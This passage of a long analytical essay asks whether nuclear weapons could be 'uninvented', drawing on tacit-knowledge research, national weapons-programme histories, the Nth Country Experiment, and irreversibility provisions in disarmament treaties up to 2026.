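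How designers worked together is stronger evidence that a book would not be enough. Younger designers took their calculations to senior ones, who had seen many tests and told them what to believe. No design went into production without extensive review. A designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their proposals. This reliance on colleagues' judgment resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which needs a working community.

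Manufacturing also took judgement. Computer-controlled machine tools had reduced but not removed the need for skilled machinists. Parts picked up nicks and scratches, and throwing away or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the factories asked designers at the laboratories whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. According to one account of production that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documents had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps themselves.

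### Witnesses with an interest

This testimony suited the people who gave it, because the laboratories were resisting a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. If designers could not fully trust their codes and their judgement came from testing, a ban would harm both the arsenal and their profession. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that some of the statements they quoted had been part of the campaign against a ban.

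They replied that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. They added that computer specialists might have gained from claiming that codes were enough, but none of those interviewed did so, and some gave good reasons for rejecting the claim.

The supporters of a ban are more convincing, because they were conceding a point that their opponents used against them. The computer specialists' interests are less clear, because they needed tests to check their codes. Even so, people on both sides of the dispute are unlikely to have agreed on something false about their own work. The designers may well have exaggerated how much a ban would hurt, but they probably did not make up the role of judgement.

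A more serious difficulty is that almost all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons. The armed services wanted as much explosive power as possible for a given weight, and the two laboratories competed to supply it. This pushed their designs towards what designers called the cliff, where a small change in conditions could greatly reduce the yield. Everyone agreed that weapons near the cliff required experienced judgement, but people disagreed about how much was needed for larger, simpler weapons, which are more forgiving. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the United States could lose the ability to make its current warheads, but weaker evidence about the crude bomb that a desperate government might settle for.

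For this reason MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at other countries' first bombs, which were simpler. Later programmes generally took longer than the American one, including some that had a description of an earlier weapon. But nearly all of these countries also had to make their own fissile material, and some were in less of a hurry, so MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to infer how long the design itself takes.

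### The limits they set

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to overstate their conclusion. They agreed with their opponents that knowing a bomb is possible would encourage anyone who tried to build one again. They also pointed out that other industries keep related skills alive, and that a crude weapon might need much less skill than any programme had yet used.

The nuclear power industry has the most relevant skills. Its workers handle and shape fissile materials, and its designers calculate how neutrons behave in them. Reactor designers want a steady chain reaction rather than an explosive one, but they use similar theory, experiments and computer models to weapons designers. Foreign help with nuclear power did not directly assist South Africa's weapons programme, but it made the country's nuclear engineers more competent. Expertise in shaping explosions also exists outside nuclear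 weapons laboratories, in mining and the manufacture of anti-tank weapons. James Tuck, who suggested a central idea for implosion at Los Alamos, had worked on armour-piercing charges in Britain.

This is a large concession, because a disarmed world that kept its power stations and conventional armies would go on training people in much of what a bomb requires. It would lose the experience of combining those skills and testing the result, but nobody has measured how much of the necessary skill that represents. The concession also means that two countries could disarm on the same day and lose their skills at very different rates, depending on what other work their engineers did.

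A country can also buy equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. By 1995, computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had in the early 1970s were cheap and easy to get. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought such purchases made building a bomb easier but did not remove the need for skilled people. They cited Iraq, which had bought a great deal of equipment by 1991 and still had no bomb.

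The question of crude weapons is harder to settle because nobody is known to have tried the simplest route. Every well-documented programme was large, but that may reflect what governments wanted, since most saw their first bomb as a step towards a bigger arsenal. Fissile material was also so expensive that economising on design made no sense. The plutonium for the first American implosion bombs cost about a billion dollars at 1940s prices, so a few thousand more explosive trials added little to the bill. A group that had bought or stolen its material, and did not mind an unreliable weapon, would have less reason to be so careful.

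Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb built in a garage as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis. He and his co-authors still thought that terrorists with fissile material could succeed, but only with specialists in several fields. They added that written instructions existed, but that the work was unlikely to go smoothly for people who had never done it. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the later analysis but did not rule out Taylor's earlier view.

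If a crude bomb takes little skill to build, disarmament could not uninvent nuclear weapons altogether, though it could still uninvent the light, reliable warheads that fit on missiles. A world in which states could rebuild only crude bombs would be less dangerous in some ways than today's, although the first state to rebuild one would still have a nuclear monopoly.

### Skill, materials and interests

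Because of these limits, MacKenzie and Spinardi did not propose to rely on forgetting. They argued that uninventing the bomb would require work on tacit knowledge, fissile material and what they called the translation of interests. They borrowed the last term from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how inventors win support by giving other people new goals and a stake in the result. An invention succeeds partly because institutions and allies support it and careers depend on it, so uninventing the bomb would mean giving the people involved other goals.

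Governments had concentrated on fissile material, perhaps because it is physical and inspectors can count it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also discussed interests, quoting the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who said that nuclear weapons would stop spreading only if nations came to believe they were safer without them. They thought verbal persuasion would not be enough, but did not say what would be, and admitted that they had not begun to sketch how disarmament could last. Ritchie has since developed this side of the argument, and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex.

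The need for tacit knowledge slows weapons programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a moving object and can steady an otherwise unstable system. Suppose that other states need eighteen months to notice a secret programme and respond. A government with a trained team might build a bomb in a year, before the others could respond. If its people had to learn by trial and error and took two and a half years, the others would have a year to spare. Dennis described the same effect when he called the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a "show stopper".

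The loss of weapons skill gives the most protection when a state has to make new fissile material, because that work takes years and is hard to hide. Building the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, took 45,000 workers at its peak, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that, with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, other countries might well detect such an effort before it succeeded. A state that had hidden enough material before it disarmed would escape most of this scrutiny, because it would only have to relearn design and manufacture, which a much smaller group could do indoors.

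The comparison with friction is more persuasive than the claim that nuclear weapons can be uninvented, because it does not require all the skill to be lost. Even a partial loss adds some delay. But skill is so hard to measure that nobody can say beforehand how long the delay would be.

### Losing the skill by accident

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a country might also lose much of its weapons skill without disarming. By 1995 the United States, Britain and Russia had stopped testing and seemed unlikely to commission many new designs. Their laboratories would be left to maintain old weapons. As the people who had designed and tested those weapons retired, materials would slowly decay and technicians would replace worn parts, and someone would have to decide whether these changes mattered.

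When 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss its future, several worried about this loss of skill. One feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if they had designed them or wanted to please someone in Washington. He was as worried about overconfidence as about lost skill, because without tests, people who had lost their judgement might never find out. Designers had come to trust their computer codes too much during a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961. One participant said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and the published record shows no objection.

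Another senior figure at Los Alamos asked his colleagues to imagine that, twenty years later, an inspection team notices a change in the appearance of a stored weapon. The team calls the laboratory to ask whether the weapon is still safe and would still work. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim to know whether the team could rely on the answer.

Some of the skill can remain after the last designer who has seen a test is gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi had themselves found that machinists and production workers hold part of it. Staff at a laboratory that stays open can also keep learning.

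In the imaginary telephone call, for example, an engineer might find a discoloured part, a chemist might explain the colour, and a designer might judge whether it would affect the explosion. None of them could answer the question alone. If they deal with enough such cases together, they may learn things about old warheads that the original designers never needed to know.

The new knowledge would not replace everything that had been lost. A designer who has never seen a test lacks experience that her predecessors had, even if she understands ageing better than they did. For uninvention, what matters is how much of the new knowledge would help someone make a weapon from nothing. Knowing why a part has changed colour would help with some of that work, but it is a poor substitute for having designed a weapon and watched it fail.

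Accidental uninvention is therefore less likely while a laboratory stays open, because it can adapt to losing particular people. Closing it would probably do more damage than losing any one group of specialists. A government could keep every file and give every engineer a civilian job, and still lose the working relationships that connected their knowledge.

No country with a large arsenal has ever closed its weapons complex, so the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested remain a guess.

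## The case that technologies end by being abandoned, not forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi disagree with their opponents about whether people could forget how to make nuclear weapons, but both sides treat forgetting as the test. Ward Wilson, an American who wrote *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), thinks it is the wrong test. He argues that nobody ever disinvents a technology, and that people stop using it because something better comes along or because they decide it was never much good.

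One of Wilson's examples is the penny-farthing, the bicycle with a huge front wheel that was fashionable in the 1870s. Its riders sat so high up that falls were dangerous. When bicycles with a chain and two equal wheels appeared in the 1880s, people bought those instead. The knowledge of how to make penny-farthings didn't have to be destroyed, and a few enthusiasts still build and race them. Wilson thinks nuclear weapons could be abandoned in the same way if governments came to see them as clumsy, dangerous tools with few uses.

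The United States has already given up some nuclear weapons without forgetting how to make them. The US Army acquired nuclear artillery shells in the 1950s, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate them. But the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance whose armies the shells were meant to be used against, had just dissolved, and the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

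### Are nuclear weapons useful?

Governments still want nuclear weapons, which weakens Wilson's comparison with the penny-farthing. A country that kept its nuclear weapons after all others had disarmed might also gain an advantage, whereas keeping a penny-farthing after everybody else has switched gives none. As other nuclear powers disarm, an arsenal becomes less useful for deterring them but more useful for threatening countries that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The last arsenal might therefore be worth more to its owner than any arsenal is today, so its owner would have the strongest reason to keep it.

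Wilson replies that the weapons have never been as useful as people think. American aircraft bombed 68 Japanese cities in the summer of 1945, nearly all with conventional bombs. By his count, Hiroshima came second in people killed, fourth in area destroyed and seventeenth in the share of the city destroyed. Japan's leaders had already lost dozens of cities without surrendering, so Wilson credits their surrender to the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August. He also points to later failures of deterrence, such as Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a territory of nuclear-armed Britain.

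Historians disagree about why Japan surrendered. Sadao Asada, who worked from Japanese records, concluded that the bomb shocked the leadership more than the Soviet attack did. The two came within three days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is more relevant, because a monopoly is what opponents of abolition fear most. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But the Americans had few bombs then, and the Soviet Union let their supply aircraft through, perhaps because it feared a war.

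Wilson's argument requires only that governments could come to believe nuclear weapons are useless, even if they are not. All of them would have to believe it, though. Cyclists could give up the penny-farthing even if a few others kept theirs, but eight nuclear powers would probably not disarm while a ninth kept its weapons.

### Japan and the gun

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up an effective weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers and generals were winning battles with them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argued that Japan then chose to return to the sword. The shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, took control of gunmaking and gradually ordered fewer guns. Many warriors disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained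 swordsman. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and offered the story as evidence that people can give up a technology.

Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. David Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, described a countryside full of guns, which farmers used against wild boar and other pests. Regional lords also kept guns in their armouries. After the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, the country had no major war for more than two centuries, so warriors hardly used their swords in battle either. The peace seems to explain the decline of military guns better than any dislike of them does.

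The peace also depended on having no strong enemy abroad. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate and the regional lords hurried to rearm. The domain of Saga, working from a Dutch book, failed repeatedly before casting usable iron cannon. Rearming took about fifteen years, and by the civil war of 1868 both sides were fighting with modern rifles, most of them bought from foreign dealers. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state could not buy them from abroad, but it might decide to rearm as quickly as Japan did.

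### What keeps a weapons complex going

The shogunate could shrink gunmaking without banning it, because gunmakers need orders. Ritchie makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, drawing on research which finds that large technical systems, such as electricity grids, need people to hold them together. A state stays nuclear-armed only as long as its government funds the work, laboratories train recruits, engineers refurbish warheads and politicians agree that the effort is worthwhile. If they stop, the weapons complex starts to break down, and it becomes harder to rebuild as time passes.

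Ritchie wrote partly to answer people such as Colby, who think disarmament is practically impossible. The slogan that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented makes them sound like a fact of nature that people could only try to suppress. Ritchie argues instead that it takes effort to keep nuclear weapons in existence.

He divides the system into four kinds of element. Materials include fissile material, factories and tools. Competencies are what people know how to do, including their tacit knowledge. Meanings are the beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary and legitimate. Institutions are the organisations and settled practices that connect the other three. He took the first three from sociologists who study everyday practices and added institutions himself.

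The elements can survive after the links between them break. Suppose a government closes its pit factory. The machinists go to work for an aircraft manufacturer, the plutonium goes into a guarded store and the drawings go into an archive. A later government could rehire the machinists and take the plutonium out of storage. Restarting production becomes much harder only when the elements are lost, as when the machinists have died and the plutonium has been made unusable.

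Ritchie describes this difference with two terms from Koretsky, who studies how technologies decline. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology but everything else it needs remains in place, so reviving it can be straightforward. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the people with the skills have left or died, or the law forbids essential parts, and only disconnected remnants survive. Revival is still possible but very difficult. Ritchie thinks the American weapons complex was in weak decline in the 1990s until the government acted to prevent a strong decline.

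The penny-farthing is only in weak decline, since any competent metalworker could build one this month. That does not matter for a bicycle, but if nuclear weapons were only in weak decline, several states could rearm within weeks, creating the nervous world that Schelling described. Wilson is right that a technology can end without anyone forgetting it, but how much people have forgotten about making nuclear weapons affects how dangerous the world is after states abandon them.

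### Stigma

Ritchie gives as much attention to what a weapon means to a society as to the skill needed to make it. He thinks a weapon is most securely abandoned when a society finds it so disgusting that using it again is almost unthinkable. His examples of practices with this kind of stigma are slavery, genocide and chemical warfare. Making any of them respectable again in a country like Britain would take enormous social change, though he allows that it could happen.

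A simple sum shows why stigma may matter as much as lost skill:

chance of rearming = chance that a government tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

If there is a 20 per cent chance that a disarmed state will try to rearm within some period, and a 50 per cent chance that an attempt will succeed, the chance that it rearms is 10 per cent. Halving either number reduces this to 5 per cent. A taboo that prevents half of all attempts therefore reduces the risk as much as a loss of skill that halves the chance of success.

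Stigma could reduce the second number too. Skilled engineers might refuse to join a project that their friends would find repellent, and those who did join would be more likely to report it. Other governments might respond faster to a violation that outraged their voters than to a technical breach of a treaty.

Stigma would stop half-hearted attempts to build nuclear weapons, but the attempts that remained would be more likely to succeed than the average. A government that breaks a strong taboo is probably desperate or ruthless, and so likely to spend heavily and ignore safety rules.

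Chemical weapons are the best of Ritchie's examples to compare with nuclear ones. Any country with a modern chemical industry could make them, and nearly all have agreed not to. Yet Iraq used them in the 1980s, and Syria killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013. Armies also had practical reasons to give them up, because wind and protective clothing make them unreliable in battle. On this record, most states will leave a stigmatised weapon alone when they have little need for it, but nuclear disarmament would require more than that.

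Nuclear weapons are also harder to abandon because many people in the countries that have them associate them with good things. Ritchie cites William Walker's work on how nuclear weapons become embedded in a society, for instance through military doctrine, ideas of national identity and international prestige. People in regions that depend on a weapons plant will defend it whatever they think of deterrence. Research on other large systems suggests that mature ones rarely change direction without an outside shock, such as a war or an oil crisis.

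For the same reason, Ritchie thinks that ending a weapons complex would require creating new institutions as well as closing old ones. When the nuclear powers stopped explosive tests, governments set up a worldwide network of monitoring stations and an organisation to run it. The United States also created stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain its warheads without explosive tests. Both employ people whose work depends on testing not resuming, which helps make the decision to stop hard to reverse.

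### A scale of irreversibility

In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) gave the first detailed account of how far a state would have to dismantle its weapons complex before others could feel safe. The Swiss government commissioned the study from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verifying treaties. Cliff et al. rejected the dictionary meaning of "irreversible", because a state with enough will and resources can always rearm, and suggested that it might be better to speak of unarmed states than disarmed ones. They proposed a scale based on how costly and difficult rearming would be.

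At the bottom of the scale, a state has taken apart its warheads but kept everything else, including the parts. Towards the top, it has no means of producing nuclear weapons at all. Ritchie extends the scale further, because a country with nuclear power stations or nuclear-powered submarines is better placed to rearm than one without. He adds the closure of civil nuclear plants, then limits on major conventional weapons, and finally a change in cultures that value large armed forces. The stages run roughly as follows, with the first three rows based on Cliff and colleagues and the last two on Ritchie:

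| What the state has given up | What would still help it to rearm |
|---|---|
| Assembled warheads | Warhead parts, fissile material, weapons plants and their staff |
| Also the parts and all weapons-usable material | Plants that could make more of both |
| Also those plants, and missiles and aircraft for nuclear use | Civil reactors and nuclear engineers |
| Also civil nuclear power | General industry and conventional forces |
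| Also major conventional weapons, and the culture that values them | General industry and published physics |

The lower stages are easier to define because they concern things inspectors can see. Cliff and colleagues listed a state's stock of pits, its other fissile material, its ability to make more of either, its assembly plants and its delivery systems as the five factors that matter most once it has dismantled its warheads. They called lasting knowledge and expertise critically important, but treated them separately from these five. A state could therefore be near the top of their scale and still employ every weapons designer it ever had. Another state might have kept its plutonium but have nobody left who knew how to use it.

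They also distinguished irreversibility from verification, which diplomats often mention together. Inspectors can deter a government from rearming by making it likely that others will find out, but they cannot stop it. Destroying a plant that enriches uranium, or raises its proportion of uranium-235, makes rearming harder even if nobody is watching.

### How much is enough

No state could make its disarmament totally irreversible, and demanding this might prevent disarmament from starting. In 2018 a working group chaired by Britain and the Netherlands, part of an international partnership on disarmament verification, distinguished total from adequate irreversibility. Total irreversibility would guarantee that a state could never rearm, while adequate irreversibility means making rearmament hard enough. Ritchie accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons eventually,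 and treats total irreversibility as an ideal that can guide policy although nobody will achieve it. Ford's objection that irreversible disarmament is a fiction therefore applies only to the total kind.

A sensible standard for "adequate" is the time that other states need to notice and respond. By that standard, an enrichment plant might be tolerable only with inspectors inside it, so how much a state must dismantle depends on how closely others will watch it.

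Even then, governments may disagree about what is adequate. A country that borders a former nuclear power has more to fear from a mistake than one on another continent. Closing civil reactors everywhere would reassure the neighbours, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear energy, and many of them want more of it to replace fossil fuels. Ritchie says that closing the reactors would make disarmament harder to reverse, but he does not say that lasting disarmament requires it.

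### What the treaties require

Governments have adopted the word "irreversible" without agreeing what it means. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that "the principle of irreversibility" should apply to nuclear disarmament and to related arms control and reductions, but they did not define it. At their 2010 review they promised to apply it, along with verifiability and transparency, but again did not define it. Norway delivered a joint statement on irreversibility at a preparatory meeting in April 2025, but the next review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, as the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

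Proposals to ban the weapons outright have been more specific, though they differ in what they require. A model convention that Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted to the United Nations in 2007 would have required states to dismantle and irreversibly disable warheads and their components, which is near the bottom of the scale. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, goes much further. Its text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides for an international authority to "negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear-weapons programmes". This covers facilities as well as warheads, and a state must either eliminate the facilities or convert them irreversibly to other uses. Like the older treaty, it protects the right to civil nuclear energy, so it does not go as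 far as Ritchie's extension.

The treaty does not explain when a conversion counts as irreversible. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations could, after some changes, make highly enriched uranium, so depending on how strictly the treaty is read, a state might have to demolish the plant or might be allowed to keep running it under inspection. The parties agreed in 2022 that a nuclear-armed state that joined would have up to ten years to destroy its weapons, but they did not decide who would check the work. They were still discussing which institutions and techniques to use in September 2026, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, an article by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki on the treaty's coming review conference.

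That conference, the treaty's first, met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Most of the reported decisions concern victims. Edith Lederer's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a new programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and groups willing to help them. It also reports that the parties put off creating a trust fund. Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026) lists verification among the subjects on which the conference made progress. But neither his summary nor the news reports mention an agreed definition of irreversible elimination or the choice of an authority to verify it.

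The conference further strengthened the stigma. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the parties condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urged every other country to join. Seventy-five countries now belong to the treaty and another 26 have signed it. However, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and the parties expressed alarm at growing reliance on nuclear deterrence. Stigma can only do what Ritchie hopes if it takes hold in the countries that own the weapons, and so far it is strongest in countries that never had any.

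Leaving "irreversible" undefined has caused few problems so far, because no nuclear-armed state has joined and there is nothing to verify. Under the treaty, the authority would negotiate the details with each nuclear-armed state that joins. This flexibility is useful because a country with one reactor would need different terms from a country with fifty. But it also lets the first nuclear-armed state to join help decide what counts as irreversible, when the other parties would be very anxious not to lose it.

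## How much later programmes gained from earlier designs

At least three countries started with another country's design, so their programmes test how much a description of a working bomb helps. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese design.

MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the first five nuclear powers:

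| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Some British scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A stolen description |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Veterans of Los Alamos and their notes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Scraps of Soviet data |

None of the later four was quicker than the Americans, who had no earlier bomb to copy.

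### The Soviet and British copies

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the bomb in June 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers later that year. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked.

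When Khariton requested 70 people to staff his design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's papers had done little to reduce the experimental work, because his staff still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Engineering gave them the most trouble. The physicists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to take charge of the engineering. The finished bomb was very close to the American one but not identical.

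Khariton had a reason to play down the spies, because when he published his account in 1993, veterans of Soviet intelligence were claiming much of the credit for the bomb. Fuchs's papers, together with the official history that the American government published in 1945, certainly gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. In 1951 Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design. If that is roughly when they would have succeeded without Fuchs, his papers saved them about two years. The papers may have saved them more, since the designers had also learned from building the first bomb.

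Britain had people as well as papers, since more than twenty members of its wartime team had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, and an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, but they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare Britain most of the work. Fuchs was particularly useful because he had a memory his colleagues thought outstanding and had also taken papers with him.

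The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But they had worked in different parts of the laboratory and had not covered all of it between them. They also knew what a finished part should be like without necessarily knowing how to make it. In 1944 British planners had expected the whole atomic research establishment, including its work on reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

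Tacit knowledge explains only part of this. The British also had to repeat experiments that a few tables of figures from American files would have made unnecessary. They changed the design for safety reasons, not because they lacked skill. They thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb, so they wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight, but then they worried about an accident during the assembly. William Penney, the project's leader, reluctantly altered the design in September 1950, and his team changed it again the following year. By then they were no longer copying a bomb they knew would work. Their trials did not reassure them until the summer of 1952, and they tested the bomb that October.

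### France, China and Pakistan

France, which is not known to have copied anyone, took as long as Britain did. Some French scientists had worked on fissile material during the war, but none had designed weapons. By 1957 more than 750 people were working on the French bomb, not counting those producing plutonium, and the number tripled within two years.

China got less Soviet help with its bomb than it expected. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb, then broke the promise. Soviet advisers trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but the Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet government withdrew its experts in 1960, the designers left behind shredded papers from which the Chinese could still read some useful data. China's effort took nine years and several hundred thousand people, including tens of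 thousands of peasants the government taught to look for uranium.

Pakistan would be the best test of copying a design if more were known about its programme. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a Chinese test in 1966. Dennis cites press reports that China did this in 1982 and also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. One official remarked that having a cookbook does not mean you can make the cake at the first attempt, and by American accounts Pakistan still needed several years to master the design.

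Dennis concludes that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. If the reports are right, a shortage of uranium cannot explain the delay, which makes this case stronger than the Soviet or British one. But the evidence comes from journalists and unnamed officials. Because Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, nobody outside the programme can say with confidence when it first had a working bomb.

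### First tests that worked, and some that did not

By 1995 six countries were known to have tested a nuclear explosive (the five in the table and India), and all six had apparently succeeded the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this counted against their view. If first designs worked only half the time, the chance of six successes in a row would be 1 in 64. The run ended in 2006, when North Korea's first test produced an explosion of less than a kiloton, which most foreign analysts judged a partial failure.

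The successes are less surprising than the sum suggests, because governments chose when to test, and their scientists had spent years before that on trials without fissile material. The successes show that the teams had learned enough by the time they tested, not that there was little to learn. They are better evidence against the stronger claim that designers must learn from earlier nuclear explosions to get a bomb to work. A disarmed state could probably still build a simple bomb that worked the first time, even after its last designer with test experience had died.

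Livermore, the United States' second nuclear weapons laboratory, did worse than these foreign beginners. When it opened in September 1952, few of its staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Its core was a group of about forty from the University of California at Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Anyone with the right security clearance could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but poor relations between the laboratories made it harder to ask questions in person.

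Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower under the bomb standing. In 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and no Livermore test succeeded until March 1955.

Dennis treats this as evidence of how hard it is to make a weapon without experience, even with full access to the files. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, which might have failed for experienced designers too. Livermore could also risk failure because the United States had plenty of fissile material and could run another test. The failures therefore suggest that files do not give newcomers the judgement to depart safely from a proven design. They are much weaker evidence about whether the same people could have copied one.

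Hydrogen bombs were generally easier for later programmes to develop. The United States took seven years from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb test. By MacKenzie's dates, the Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought tacit knowledge might matter less for hydrogen bombs, partly because the designers they interviewed were more confident in the theory of the fusion stage than in that of the fission stage. But each of these later programmes already had a team that had built a fission bomb, and each knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had seriously doubted. If the same pattern held for a rearming state, most of the delay would come before its first crude bomb, and more powerful weapons might follow fairly soon.

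### What the dates leave out

These dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because every country in the table also had to make its own fissile material. That job can go on alongside the design work, so the slower of the two sets the date:

time to first test ≈ the longer of (time to design the weapon, time to make the material)

Suppose a country needs four years to make the material and, meanwhile, three years to design the weapon from scratch or one year with a stolen description. It tests after four years either way, so the description saves two years of design work without bringing the test forward. A historian who looked only at the dates might wrongly conclude that the description was useless or that copying was very hard.

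Something like this may have happened in the Soviet Union, where the first plutonium production reactor did not start up until June 1948, fourteen months before the test. In Britain the plutonium supply and the design both ran late, and staff were still solving problems with each in the last year before the British test.

Livermore is the exception, since it could use American stocks. It took two and a half years from opening to its first successful test, but it was attempting something new, so a laboratory content to copy would probably take less time.

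A disarmed state that secretly kept some fissile material would also be an exception. Each year its archives saved on design would bring the first bomb a year closer, so old designs could help such a state much more than they helped Stalin.

Governments also differed in how much they wanted a bomb and what they could spend on it. Stalin gave his scientists almost anything they asked for. British officials with other priorities refused to release skilled staff to the weapons programme, and France had strong political opposition to acquiring a bomb. The totals also depend on the start date chosen, since the Soviet programme took six years instead of four if counted from the small project that Soviet physicists began in 1943. The number of people and the amount of repeated work are better evidence than the dates, and they suggest that a description of an earlier design replaces only part of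 the effort.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore also produced the best-known evidence for the other side. In spring 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The laboratory wanted to know whether the "Nth country", whichever state next wanted a bomb, could design one from published sources. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on nuclear weapons before.

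The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the surviving records. The physicists had to design a weapon powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give anything away. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to try an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced bomb designers worked out what would have happened and sent back the result.

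The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took three, mostly part-time, for a total of about three person-years. The physicists thought they could have finished a gun-type bomb much sooner, but they chose an implosion design because they expected it to offer more room for later development and, they admitted, because it was the more appealing problem. Their design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and they then spent months briefing officials around the country. James Frank, the veteran designer who had edited their report, told them only after the last briefing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima.

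The report caused a stir when the government declassified it in 2003. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes it as an official study from the 1960s which said that there were essentially no secrets left in bomb design. But F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design for the report, were much less impressed than Frank. Their calculations, made with classified computer codes, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and they thought the physicists had no good reason to be confident about the yield. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Wellerstein as saying that nobody in the report except Frank seems to have expected the design to work as planned.

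The more recently released records favour the physicists. Frank opened the later briefings by calling the experiment a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. Censors have removed almost all the technical findings, so outsiders cannot confirm whether it would have worked. Most likely, the bomb would have exploded with a yield that its designers could not reliably predict.

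But nobody built it. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had an explosives plant, workshops and a way of making plutonium, with several hundred people to run the production plant. People with long experience of real weapons supplied the results of their experiments, so none went wrong through clumsiness. A real country would have to do the experiments itself and work out whether a strange result came from the design or from a mistake in the measurement. When asked whether any three physicists could have produced the design, Frank suggested not, and said these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on.

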